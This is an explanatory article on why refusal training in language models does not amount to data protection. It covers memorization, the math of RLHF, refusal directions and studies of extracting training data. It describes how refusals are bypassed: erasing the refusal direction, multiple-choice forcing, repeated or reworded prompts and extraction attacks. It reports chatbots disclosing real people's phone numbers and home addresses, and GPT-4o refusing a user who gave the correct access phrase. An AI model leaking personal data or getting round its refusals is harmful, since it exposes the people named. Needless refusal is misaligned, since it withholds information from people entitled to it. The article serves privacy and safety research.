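# Why training an AI model to refuse does not guarantee data protection

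## What refusal training and data protection each promise

Refusal training is a stage in the development of an AI language model that makes the model decline certain requests, such as those for help with crimes or for private or confidential information. Data protection, which is older and broader, covers the technical and legal means of controlling who can obtain, keep and use information about people, from a password on a database to a duty to delete old records. When a chatbot declines to disclose something about a person, many people take the refusal as a sign that the information is safe. Refusal training does make everyday disclosure rarer, but it may not protect the information from someone who tries harder or who gets it without using the chatbot.

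Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the email address of a named former employee of Enron, the American energy company whose internal email became public during a federal investigation. The chatbot replies that it cannot share personal contact details. It could give this same reply in at least three situations. It may not have the address, it may have the address and decline to give it, or it may not have the address but be able to find it within seconds through a web search or a connected mailbox.

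Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, asked three models for the email addresses of 200 real Enron employees whose addresses do not follow the usual patterns (first name, dot, last name and so on) and 100 invented people with invented Enron addresses. Qwen3-8B, the smallest model, refused about 86 percent of the time and produced the right address for one of the 200 real employees, even with ten attempts at each question. The far larger DeepSeek-V3.1 refused only about 9 percent of the time and produced 31 of the 200, so most of its misses were not refusals. No model produced any of the invented addresses, which indicates that the correct answers were recalled and not guessed. After further training on trivia questions that contained no addresses, every model produced more of the real ones, so the models must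 have already held those addresses before that training.

An answer that contains an email address is also weak evidence that a model has leaked personal data. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) points out that a model given the words "please send an email to" will almost always continue with something that looks like an email address, whether or not the address exists. A fair count of leaks therefore includes only addresses that researchers can find in the training data.

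Chatbots may also disclose personal information that they look up. In *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, Novak (2026) describes asking five chatbots for his own phone number. ChatGPT supplied an old but real one, apparently from a PDF of a records request he had filed with a US agency in 2016. Claude, Grok, Gemini and Perplexity refused, but Perplexity gave out his username on the messaging app Signal. Gemini also correctly named him when he entered a number he shares publicly and asked whose it was.

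In *Dear Chatbots*, Sherman (2026) asked four chatbots, "can you provide me with someone's home address?", and all four declined. The question names nobody, so the chatbots had no address to protect and were responding to the type of request. When Sherman then asked where else to look, Gemini named several people-search websites.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, it uses its weights, billions of numbers set during training, to assign a probability to every token that could come next. In an example from *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026), a model may give "cat" a higher probability than "moon" after "The dog barked at the". A separate rule then picks one token, the software adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.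 The rule often involves chance, so the same request can produce a refusal one time and someone's address another, even though the model hasn't changed.

The weights get their values in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection, much of it from the web. Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on smaller sets of data so that it follows instructions and, through refusal training, turns some of them down. The weights then stay the same during use unless someone trains the model again.

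Nobody can search a model's weights for a name. Lemley and Cooper write that even the people who build models typically do not know which information a model retains or where that information is stored. Researchers cannot directly observe memorization, the storage of specific training data in the weights, so they usually study it through the model's outputs. Refusal training changes those outputs, which makes a refusal hard to interpret as evidence of what the model has memorized.

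When someone uses the model, it also receives a text to work from, often called its context. Besides the user's question, the context may contain instructions from the company that runs the chatbot, earlier messages, documents, and notes about the user, which the surrounding software adds. A model can repeat something from its context that was never in its training data.

That surrounding software is why we distinguish the model from the system. The model is the trained weights, and the system is the whole product, including its filters, documents, memory and access rules. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) describes the layers a request passes through. A filter may reject the request before it reaches the model, the model may refuse it because of its training, and an output filter may block or edit the model's response. Any of these layers can keep memorized text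 from leaving the system, but the model still contains that text. Someone who downloads an openly released model such as Meta's Llama gets the weights, including the effects of any refusal training, but not the company's filters.

### Where private data can sit

The address in the opening example could be in several places, and refusal training bears on them very differently.

The training files are ordinary copies of text on a developer's machines, and they contain more than their collectors intended. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, cite a count of roughly 12,000 working passwords and access keys in a single archive of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages that many developers train on. Refusal training does not change these files, and anyone with access to them can read them without a model.

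Some of what is in the files also ends up in the weights. Refusal training changes only the weights, not the other places where private data can sit, and it changes them to alter how the model responds. This might weaken a memorized address or leave it intact, and the refusal does not show which. Refusal training is one of several alignment techniques, which are methods for making a model behave as its developers intend. King and Saade (2026), in *Data Privacy and Foundation Models*, judge that current alignment techniques cannot eliminate the threat of someone extracting training data from a model.

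A model can also receive data that was never in its training set. A company may connect its chatbot to a retrieval system, which looks up documents such as contracts or personnel files and gives them to the model with each question. Refusal training can make the model less likely to repeat what is in these documents, but the model has already received them.

Stored memories are facts about a user that a product keeps from one conversation to the next. Users may not know how much is stored. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested five commercial products with invented users and found that the memory shown to users revealed about 20 percent less than the products stored. Complete deletion substantially reduced disclosure, but all five products still disclosed some information afterwards. If a chatbot gives no answer about a user's illness, it may be declining to mention the illness,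 or the record may be gone.

Finally, chat logs are the company's own records of what people typed. Mireshghallah and Li report that in January 2025 security researchers found a publicly accessible database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, with more than a million lines of logs that included chat histories. They classify the model's role in this kind of leak as "not directly involved", and better refusals would not have prevented it.

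Refusal training only addresses leaks through the text the model writes. It can help protect data in the model's weights, retrieved documents and memories, but only when someone tries to get that data by asking the model.

### A tendency and a guarantee

Confidentiality concerns who can obtain which information. A medical record is confidential if the patient and the doctor can read it and the neighbor cannot. A model that refused everyone would fail the patient. OpenAI's GPT-4o made this kind of error in one test from *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025). It was instructed to keep the subject of a research symposium secret from anyone who did not give a certain access phrase, but it refused a user who gave the correct phrase. Someone counting refusals would record this as caution, but it is a confidentiality error because the user had a right to the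 information.

Refusal training makes a model usually decline requests like the ones its developers trained and tested it on. The common measure is the refusal rate, the number of refusals divided by the number of test requests, which is an average over requests the tester chose. A data protection guarantee limits the probability that an attacker obtains the data, and the limit holds for every input and every attacker within stated assumptions, including the worst request an attacker can find. In symbols, if D is the protected data and A is any attacker the assumptions allow, then Pr[A obtains D] ≤ δ, where δ is a small number fixed in advance.

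A model that usually refuses to give an address can still reveal it to someone who keeps asking, whereas a model that lacks the address will not produce it however often the user asks. If a model refuses 99 percent of requests and gives the address the rest of the time, someone who asks 100 times has about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99^100) of getting it at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. That assumption is a simplification, since a person who adjusts the wording after each failure may need far fewer than 100 attempts.

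A tendency to refuse is still worth having, since most people who ask for a stranger's address are not skilled attackers. Sherman reports a test by the technology site Futurism in which Grok, given little more than the names of 33 people who were not public figures, returned correct and current home addresses for at least ten of them. A chatbot that reliably refused such simple requests would have removed an easy way to find those addresses, but at least some of them would still have been on the data brokers' websites they came from.

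*Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) compares prompt instructions with program-enforced restrictions for AI agents in the exchange of trade documents. When only the prompt restricted certain fields of a document, those fields reached the model in 105 of 105 cases. When a program enforced the restrictions on every call for data, the fields reached it in none of 105. Both figures are test results, but the second rests on a program that applies the same rule every time, whatever the model would have done. That guarantee covers only the named fields, which may be less than users suppose, and values outside them came through in 7 of 7 cases.

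The assumptions therefore need as much attention as the limit. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023) sets out what to examine for differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change a result. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the 2023 draft and finalized it in 2025 to help organizations evaluate "promises made (and not made)" (NIST, 2025). Much of the checklist also applies to any claim that a chatbot protects personal data.

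A data protection claim has to specify which data it covers. A limit on what leaks from one email is weaker than the same limit on everything a person ever wrote, and Near and Darais warn that two guarantees with identical numbers are not directly comparable if they protect different units. The claim also has to specify whom it protects against, because a stranger at the keyboard, a colleague with an account on the same system, and an employee of the company that runs it can have access to different data.

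Attackers also differ in their access. An attacker may have only a chat window, or may be able to send thousands of automated requests, train the model further, or download the weights. Some attackers will not need the model because a breach exposes the raw data. Near and Darais note that such a breach nullifies any differential privacy guarantee for that dataset.

It is hard to determine how long the protection lasts. According to Mireshghallah and Li, who recorded the terms in September 2025, Anthropic kept ordinary conversations for 30 days if the user had opted out of training and for five years otherwise, and could keep a conversation for up to ten years if the user had rated it with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A refusal today gives little assurance about a copy that could be kept for ten years, or about a model that its owner may retrain next month.

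Finally, a guarantee must include a numerical probability of failure, which need not be zero, and specify what counts as failure. "The model refused 99 percent of our test requests" gives only the refusal rate on those requests. It doesn't measure the risk to the Enron employee in the opening example, which is the chance that someone with a given kind of access obtains the address.

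## What refusal training changes inside a model

Refusal training makes a model more likely to refuse and less likely to give any other answer, including one that contains private information it has memorized. If the model fails to refuse, the risk of a leak depends on how probable the memorized answer is relative to the other answers it might give. In the standard mathematical account, refusal training does not change that relative probability.

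### From example refusals to reinforcement learning

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning. They pair requests, such as one for a stranger's address, with suitable refusals, then train the model on the pairs much as it was trained on web pages in pretraining. This makes the words of the refusals more probable, and the model learns what a refusal looks like and when to give one. The examples need not contain the real address, and the developers may not know it.

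The next stage of training uses human preferences, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) describes the usual procedure. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person marks the better one. Developers use many such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. They commonly assume that how likely a person is to prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores, so that an answer scoring 2 points higher is preferred about 88 percent of the time. If people consistently prefer refusals to answers that disclose an address, refusals end up with higher scores.

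The original model then goes through reinforcement learning. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software shifts the weights toward answers that score well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score for drifting from the starting model, because a model trained on the score alone can end up writing nonsense. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) describes a code-writing model, trained with a weak penalty, that came to answer every prompt with a single "#", probably because the reward model had learned to favor comments in code.

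Direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. It optimizes the same objective, so the ideal result is the same.

### Why the odds stay the same

In symbols, the training looks for the model π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a request, y is an answer, r is the reward, and π₀ is the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets how heavily that movement counts. The best possible solution has a simple form:

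π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Each answer's new probability is its old probability times a factor that grows with its reward. Z(x) only rescales the results so that they add up to one. For any two answers a and b to the same request, Z(x) cancels:

π*(a | x) / π*(b | x) = [π₀(a | x) / π₀(b | x)] · exp((r(x, a) − r(x, b))/β)

If a and b earn the same reward, the last factor is 1 and their relative odds do not change. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) points this out for equally correct answers to a problem, and the same algebra applies to equally unwelcome ones. A grader checking whether an answer discloses an email address will probably mark down a real address and an invented one alike, because the grader cannot tell them apart. Training then leaves the real address as likely relative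 to the invented ones as it was before.

Suppose a model refuses 10 percent of requests for someone's email address. When it answers, it gives the true address 60 percent of the time and a wrong one otherwise. Refusal training then raises the refusal rate to 99 percent.

| Answer | Before refusal training | After refusal training | After training, if the refusal is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 10% | 99% | 0% |
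| True address | 54% | 0.6% | 60% |
| Wrong address | 36% | 0.4% | 40% |

A tester who asks in the ordinary way will measure 0.6 percent leakage, which is accurate for that way of asking. If something removes the refusal without otherwise changing the model, the leakage is 60 percent. Under the formula, a reward gap of about 6.8β between refusing and answering is enough to produce the middle column, even if the model loses nothing it has memorized.

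This idealized result assumes that training includes the drift penalty and reaches the best possible solution. Nicolicioiu and colleagues note that developers do not always use the penalty and rarely train long enough to reach the optimum. They still consider the formula a reasonable approximation, since a model that starts at π₀ and stops training early usually stays close to π₀. The formula also assumes that training can adjust each answer to each request separately, which we find harder to accept. A model uses one set of weights for every request, so teaching it to refuse one question may shift its answers to others in ways the formula does not describe.

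The odds do change if the reward distinguishes the true address from the wrong ones. Developers could do this if they had a list of real addresses to train against. If the true address scores 3β lower than a wrong one, its odds against the wrong addresses fall by a factor of about 20, and its share of the non-refusing answers falls from 60 percent to about 7 percent. This protection remains when the refusal is gone, but it is incomplete. If the wrong guesses were spread evenly over 40 addresses, the true one would still be about three times as likely as any of them, and someone who asked many times could identify it as the most frequent answer. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) also includes a proof that with this kind of drift penalty, the optimum leaves some probability on every answer the starting model could have given, including the true address.

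The reward could also have the opposite effect. If a developer penalizes invented facts, true answers score higher, and training would then make a memorized address even more likely relative to guessed ones.

There is little direct evidence on how reinforcement learning affects memorized data, as *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) notes. Pappu and colleagues ran one of the few tests. They fine-tuned Gemini Nano-1, a small Google model, on computer-generated code that included file paths with the names of invented people, and the model reproduced those paths in 54.8 percent of its completions. They then applied reinforcement learning with three strengths of drift penalty. The rate stayed at 54.8 percent with the strongest penalty but fell to 46.8 percent with the middle one and 12.6 percent with the weakest. Of 319 whole passages of memorized code, only 43 to 47 percent remained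 memorized, with little difference between the penalties. The reward was for good code and had nothing to do with refusing. Reinforcement learning can evidently remove some memorized text as a side effect, but how much depends on settings that outsiders seldom know.

### Where refusal sits in the model

Researchers have also looked inside models to see what safety training changed. In 2024 two papers suggested that the change was surprisingly small.

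*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained models with their base versions, which had no safety training, token by token on harmful answers and found that they differed mostly in the first few tokens. Forcing the base version of Meta's Llama 2 to begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut the share of harmful answers from about 69 percent to 2 percent. Pretraining had already taught the model how sentences with that opening tend to continue.

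"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" traces this shallowness to the training process. People who write example refusals do not normally write half of a harmful answer and then refuse to finish it. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces the later part of a harmful answer, so the training has few chances to correct it.

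In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They averaged the activations for harmful requests and for harmless ones, and called the difference between the averages a "direction". In 13 openly released chat models, erasing this direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones, such as a request to list the benefits of yoga. Erasing the direction had little effect on the models' other abilities, which suggests that whatever produces a refusal is largely separate from what the model knows.

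Later work suggests that refusal involves more than a single direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found regions of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of dangerous requests and of requests too vague to answer, and found distinct directions with a shared core. With the direction for safety refusals removed, models still declined roughly 30 to 50 percent of the requests in several categories unrelated to safety. But *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) found that suppressing one direction could still disable refusal in the models tested, even though several features contribute to it.

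The explanation based on first tokens also needs qualifying. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in ordered stages suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as standard preference training, and that most of this advantage persisted between the 20th and 100th tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal recognition of harm grows stronger as a harmful answer continues, although the ordinary tokens of the answer barely reveal it. Shallow refusal therefore seems to result from common training methods, which developers can improve.

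These experiments mostly used requests for harmful content. Refusing to give out someone's address may work the same way, but it would be good to test this directly.

### What remains behind a refusal

If refusal and knowledge are largely separate, a model should still hold what it refuses to say. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. They gave a model a false statement, such as one placing Seattle in France, and replaced parts of its internal state with those recorded during a true statement. Where a swap changed the model's verdict to "true", they inferred that the model was using stored knowledge. In Llama 3.1 8B, the maps of these places before and after training were almost identical, with correlations of 0.98 or higher, but the refusal direction had changed. The test used simple,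 public facts, so a rarely repeated private detail could be less likely to survive the training.

Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, tried to read refused answers directly from a model's activations. They first got around the refusals to obtain figures that models usually decline to give, such as the average IQ of people in an occupation. They then trained a simple statistical predictor to estimate these figures from the model's activations on a neutral sentence that only named the occupation. For the largest model they tested, the predictions mostly correlated with the model's own answers at around 0.7, and sometimes above 0.9. Predictors trained on a model from before refusal training sometimes worked on the later version too, but they transferred less well for political figures and invented names, which are the cases closest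 to personal data. The predictors also estimate only what the model would answer, which may not be true.

Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, tested two models on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The models refused many of the questions when they were open-ended but almost none when they were multiple choice. In the multiple-choice format, they answered the often-refused questions correctly about as often as the ones they had never refused, so a high refusal rate on a question did not mean that the model lacked the answer. The result shows that models can retain knowledge they refuse to share, but it doesn't show that they can recite all of it, because picking one answer out of four is easier than producing an email address from nothing.

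The broadest study, *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2026), compared the answers of 26 models with those of real respondents on survey questions about values in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. It also tracked one model, OLMo-3 32B, through successive training stages on 29 sensitive questions. Refusals rose from 9.3 percent after supervised fine-tuning to 18.6 percent after preference training and 35.7 percent after reinforcement learning. The accuracy of the answers it gave, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the survey average, went from 0.599 to 0.670 and then 0.667. When a model refused, the study also examined the probabilities it had assigned to the possible answers. Across the models, these withheld answers were slightly closer to the human responses than the answers the models gave (0.718 against 0.690).

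These findings may not fully apply to personal data. An average opinion can leave traces in thousands of documents, while an email address may appear in only a few. The accuracy score also gives credit for near misses, but an email address with one wrong letter is useless. The OLMo figures cover only the questions the model answered, and that group changes as refusals rise, so steady accuracy does not prove that the knowledge behind the refusals was unharmed. The average advantage of the withheld answers also disappeared when the researchers widened the sensitive group to 222 questions. The study is good evidence that a model can refuse more questions without losing the underlying knowledge, but it does not estimate how much of a memorized address survives.

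Some researchers now treat forgetting and refusing as separate training goals. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, uses one procedure to suppress an answer and another to teach the model to say the information is unavailable. Prompting the model to answer "unknown" was not enough to remove the original answer. If a response already contained part of that answer, the model tended to complete it.

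### What a refusal rate measures

A refusal rate is an average over the requests chosen for a test, so choosing different requests can give a very different rate. Jarin and colleagues found that commercial assistants refused 31.3 percent of the time when the information was an identifier but only 4.8 percent when it was a personal preference. At those rates, a test with nine questions about identifiers for every one about preferences would give a refusal rate of about 29 percent, while the reverse mix would give about 7 percent for the same assistants. The rate also depends on how refusals are counted. Many researchers search for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which can miss refusals that are worded differently or count an answer that apologizes and then supplies the information.

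Raising the refusal rate from 99 to 99.9 percent makes failures ten times rarer, but making ten times as many attempts cancels the gain. Over 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one failure is again about 63 percent. If 60 percent of failures reveal the address, as in the example above, the chance of obtaining it at least once in those attempts is about 45 percent.

Real tries are not independent, so the true risk can be lower or higher. Epifantsev and colleagues put each open question to one of their models ten times. The model never refused some questions, refused others occasionally, and refused others most of the time, so an average hides large differences between questions. As an extreme example, suppose a model with a 99.9 percent refusal rate always answers one wording in 1,000 and always refuses the other 999. Someone who picks a wording at random and keeps repeating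 it has a 0.1 percent chance of success, far below the 63 percent for 1,000 independent tries, but someone who tries all 1,000 wordings is certain to succeed. Repetition alone therefore tends to achieve less than the calculation suggests, while a search through different wordings, which someone determined to get the address would try, can achieve more.

### What refusal does well

Most people who ask for private information don't carry out this kind of search. In the worked example, refusal training cut the share of ordinary requests that reveal the address from 54 percent to 0.6 percent. If 1,000 curious people each asked once, about 6 would receive the address instead of 540. This greatly benefits the person whose address it is, even if the model has forgotten nothing.

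Refusal can also prevent accidents. Someone who wants help with a letter to a former colleague may not want the colleague's home address, and a model that has learned to withhold such details is less likely to volunteer it. If the model hasn't memorized the address, refusing keeps it from guessing wrong and giving out an unrelated person's address.

Refusal hinders someone who does intend harm. At the rates in the example, and if each try is independent, an attacker would need about 167 attempts on average to obtain the true address, compared with about two before the training. The attacker would also have to work out which of the addresses were real. This takes time and perhaps technical skill, and it leaves a record that the company can use to limit or close the account.

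Better training can make refusals even harder to bypass. Coalson and Hong repeatedly suppressed the refusal directions they had found and retrained models to refuse without them, so that the models developed backup ways to refuse. The average success rate across six known attack methods fell to 1.6 percent. The retrained models still answered an average of 88.5 percent of harmless test requests, so the drawback for ordinary users was a modest number of unnecessary refusals.

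An attacker who has downloaded an open model's weights avoids some of these obstacles. The attacker has no account that a provider could close, and only their own computers limit how many attempts they can make.

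## How training data stays in a model's weights

A model has usually memorized part of its training data by the time refusal training begins. Developers rarely intend this memorization, which results from training the model to predict text and affects some records far more than others.

### Why predicting text leads to storage

During pretraining, the software takes a passage from the training data and checks the probability p that the model gave to each next token in the passage. The penalty for each token, called the loss, is −log p. The software then adjusts the weights to slightly lower the loss on that passage.

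A model can lower its loss on most text by learning patterns that many passages share, such as grammar. This doesn't work for a phone number, because the surrounding text rarely predicts its digits. If each digit is one token, guessing at random gives a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, per digit, or about 23 for a ten-digit number. The model can bring that loss close to zero only by storing the number.

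In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with invented job applications. They fine-tuned models to give each applicant's "portal number", which an unstated rule determined from six details in the application. When the rule was simple, the models learned it within a few passes through the data and memorized almost nothing. When the rule was too hard to learn, the models instead linked each number to the applicant's name and ID.

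Lemley and Cooper describe memorized text as text to which a model gives unusually high probability, so at each step the original next token is far more likely than any alternative. The weights do not store the text as a file. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B generated a near-exact copy of all 304 pages of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* when given a short snippet from the opening. The same procedure failed for Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, although that book was also in the training data. Some estimates put the memorized share of training data between 0.1 and 10 percent, but Lemley and Cooper warn against generalizing from them because the figures depend on the model, the data and the extraction method.

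### Repeated, rare and unusual records

Each extra copy of a record gives the training software another chance to lower the model's loss on it. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of repetition in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They gave GPT-Neo models the beginnings of passages from their training data and checked whether the next 50 tokens matched. The share of matches rose with the logarithm of the number of copies, and a tenfold increase in model size added 19 percentage points. To check whether larger models were just better at predicting text, the researchers gave the same beginnings to GPT-2 models, which had different training data. GPT-2 completed about 6 percent of the passages, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40 percent. The sample deliberately included many repeated passages, so 40 percent is not an estimate for the training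 data as a whole.

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) inserted synthetic biographies into pretraining data up to 256 times each, choosing at random which ones to repeat. After 16 copies, an attacker who already had the rest of a biography could extract the missing details from a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) with close to 100 percent accuracy. An attacker with only the name did much worse. With the same number of copies in a training set five times as large, the model memorized the biographies less well, so memorization depends on how common a record is relative to the rest of the data.

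Memorization also depended on when the biographies appeared in training. The final model had not memorized them when they appeared only in the first quarter, but it memorized more when they appeared only in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout.

Rewording the biographies did not prevent memorization. At high repetition, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases answered name-only queries better than the one trained on exact copies. A simple question may therefore reveal more about someone whose details appear on many differently worded web pages than about someone whose details appear on many copies of one page.

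Rare records are less likely to stay in the weights, but some do. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) compared memorized passages that occurred more than five times in the Pythia models' training data with those that occurred five times or fewer. Training on other data kept weakening the models' memory of the frequent passages, so the models needed further copies to restore it. The same training barely affected their memory of the rare passages, apparently because it changed the weights in directions mostly unrelated to them. The weakening was also milder in larger models, which helps explain why they memorize more.

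Exact reproduction of personal details also rose with model size and the amount of pretraining in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026). Even the smallest Pythia model tested, with 160 million parameters, reproduced 2.7 percent of the instances exactly. One person's exposure can also depend on other people's records. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) reports that adding personal information can increase memorization of other personal information, and that removing some can cause a model to memorize other details.

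### Fine-tuning on private records

A company that fine-tunes a model on patient files or support tickets uses far less data than pretraining does, and more of it is confidential. To measure what such a model memorizes, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues split each dataset in half and trained one model on each half. They then compared the probabilities that the two models gave to the same sensitive detail:

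log p(detail | model trained on it) − log p(detail | model trained on the other half)

Patterns present in both halves raise both probabilities, so they largely cancel out. The remainder comes mostly from the particular record. The datasets were student essays containing real personal details, the invented job applications, and medical cases to which the researchers had added invented patient identifiers.

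Developers commonly stop fine-tuning when the validation loss, measured on examples kept out of training, is at its lowest. Memorization kept rising after that point and leveled off only after about ten times as much training. It was also higher with smaller datasets and with higher learning rates, which adjust the weights more at each step. Higher learning rates led to more memorization even among models with the same training loss.

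Stopping early helped least with rare, unpredictable details. In one experiment, the researchers mixed a few examples containing a random "favorite number" into a set of 2,000 ordinary job applications. When these examples made up 1 percent of the set, the model memorized their numbers far more strongly than when it trained on the same few examples alone. The ordinary applications kept the validation loss falling for several more passes, and each pass repeated the random numbers. A phone number in a student essay is similarly rare and unpredictable, so a good validation loss is poor evidence that a company's model has not memorized the number.

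Model size had no consistent effect on memorization when training stopped at the lowest validation loss. Larger models memorized more of the medical cases, but on the essays the largest model memorized the most when all the models used the same learning rate and the least once the researchers lowered its rate. With longer training, larger models memorized more. These comparisons covered models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, so they do not overturn the pretraining results, but they mean that a company cannot judge the risk of fine-tuning from model size alone.

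### Three ways to define memorization

Researchers define memorization by what a model does in a test, and different tests can give different answers for the same record.

Discoverable memorization means that a model correctly completes a training passage when a tester supplies the text that came before it in the training data. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789", and a model given the first four words continues with the number. The largest GPT-Neo model completed more of the test passages when it was given more of the preceding text, 33 percent after 50 tokens and 65 percent after 450.

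Memorization is extractable when someone without the training data can find a prompt that makes the model output part of it. For example, an attacker might enter a few words from Wikipedia and receive a stranger's phone number from the training data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) prompted nine open models with five-token snippets from Wikipedia and generated a billion tokens with each. They obtained between about 365,000 and 2.9 million different 50-token strings of training data per model. An earlier attack on GPT-2 had confirmed only about 600 memorized passages. Nasr and colleagues attribute most of the difference to being able to search the training data automatically, whereas the earlier researchers had to check outputs by hand.

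The probabilistic definition counts tries. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, ask whether n attempts with the true preceding text would produce the passage at least once with probability p or higher. If a single attempt succeeds with probability q, the condition is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≥ p

In one example, the model Pythia 12B had to complete a 50-token passage. The usual test makes one attempt and always takes the most probable token. Under this test, the model got the first 36 tokens right, but the correct 37th token ranked second, and the rest of the output no longer matched the passage. When each token was instead chosen at random from the 40 most probable, weighted by their probabilities, the chance of producing the whole passage was 16.2 percent per attempt. An attacker would need about six attempts on average,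 and 14 for a 90 percent chance of success.

The usual test would record this passage as not memorized. That error is serious for personal data, because someone who can check a phone number by calling it needs the model to produce it only once. Testers can avoid the error without making all the attempts by calculating q from the model's token probabilities.

Tests that require an exact match can also miss memorized text. Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce about 10 to 20 percent of the passages that earlier researchers had recorded as memorized, probably because of small numerical differences in hardware and software.

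### Why researchers look for 50 tokens

A match between a model's output and its training data is good evidence of memorization only if the model is unlikely to have produced the same words without storing them. Nasr and colleagues therefore require at least 50 matching tokens in a row, or roughly 37 words. They chose this length by checking news articles written after the training data was collected for overlaps with that data. Apart from direct quotations, they found none longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe.

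Counting shorter matches can greatly inflate the results. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) criticizes *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90 percent of a book. That paper's measure counted runs of only five matching words and pooled them across 100 outputs for every excerpt. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the excerpts, so a model could have rebuilt short phrases from words in the summaries. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the measure gave 20 to 51 percent coverage even though no single output matched its excerpt for more than 20 words in a row.

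Cooper accepts that the longest matches in that paper, which run to hundreds of words, are real extraction. But Cooper objects to the total, because the researchers did not run the same procedure on books published after the models were trained. Any matches in those books would have shown how many to expect without memorization.

Most email addresses and phone numbers are much shorter than 50 tokens, so this standard would miss a phone number that appeared on its own. But length is only a rough guide to how hard something is to guess. A random guess has one chance in ten billion of matching a given ten-digit number, whereas a capable model may easily produce five common words in the right order. For short personal details, testers need to know how much of the answer the model could have worked out from the prompt.

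### Memorized addresses and correct guesses

A model that is given a person's name and employer can guess an email address such as first.last@company. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined how many apparent leaks could be guesses of this kind. For each test, they found the longest run of characters shared by the prompt and the correct answer, then divided its length by the length of the answer. A score near 1 means the prompt already contained almost the whole answer.

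Researchers tested three multilingual models in 32 languages. Given the 100 tokens that preceded each detail in the training data, the largest model correctly completed about 1.1 percent of email addresses and 0.2 percent of phone numbers. The average score was 0.90 for the correctly completed addresses and 0.50 for the others. When they counted only cases with scores below 0.5, the success rate fell to almost zero in every language. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a nearly identical number in the prompt, such as a fax number that differed by one or two digits.

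When prompts supplied a person's name and asked for an email address, the models gave the correct one in at most about 0.06 percent of cases. Roughly 80 percent of the correct answers were Gmail addresses, most of which closely resembled the person's name. When the prompt gave strong clues, the models could also produce correct addresses that were not in their training data, which is clear evidence of guessing.

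Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier tests substantially overestimated how much personal information models memorize. Their evidence is persuasive for the models they tested, but their method may also undercount. A model can memorize an address that follows the usual pattern, but a test that excludes easy guesses will not count it. They also counted only the model's most probable answer, which can miss memorized text, as the example from Hayes and colleagues shows. The largest of the three models had 13 billion parameters, and the tests did not cover fine-tuning on private data. In the Enron test by Zhang and Mireshghallah, the far larger DeepSeek-V3.1 recalled some addresses that did not follow the usual patterns.

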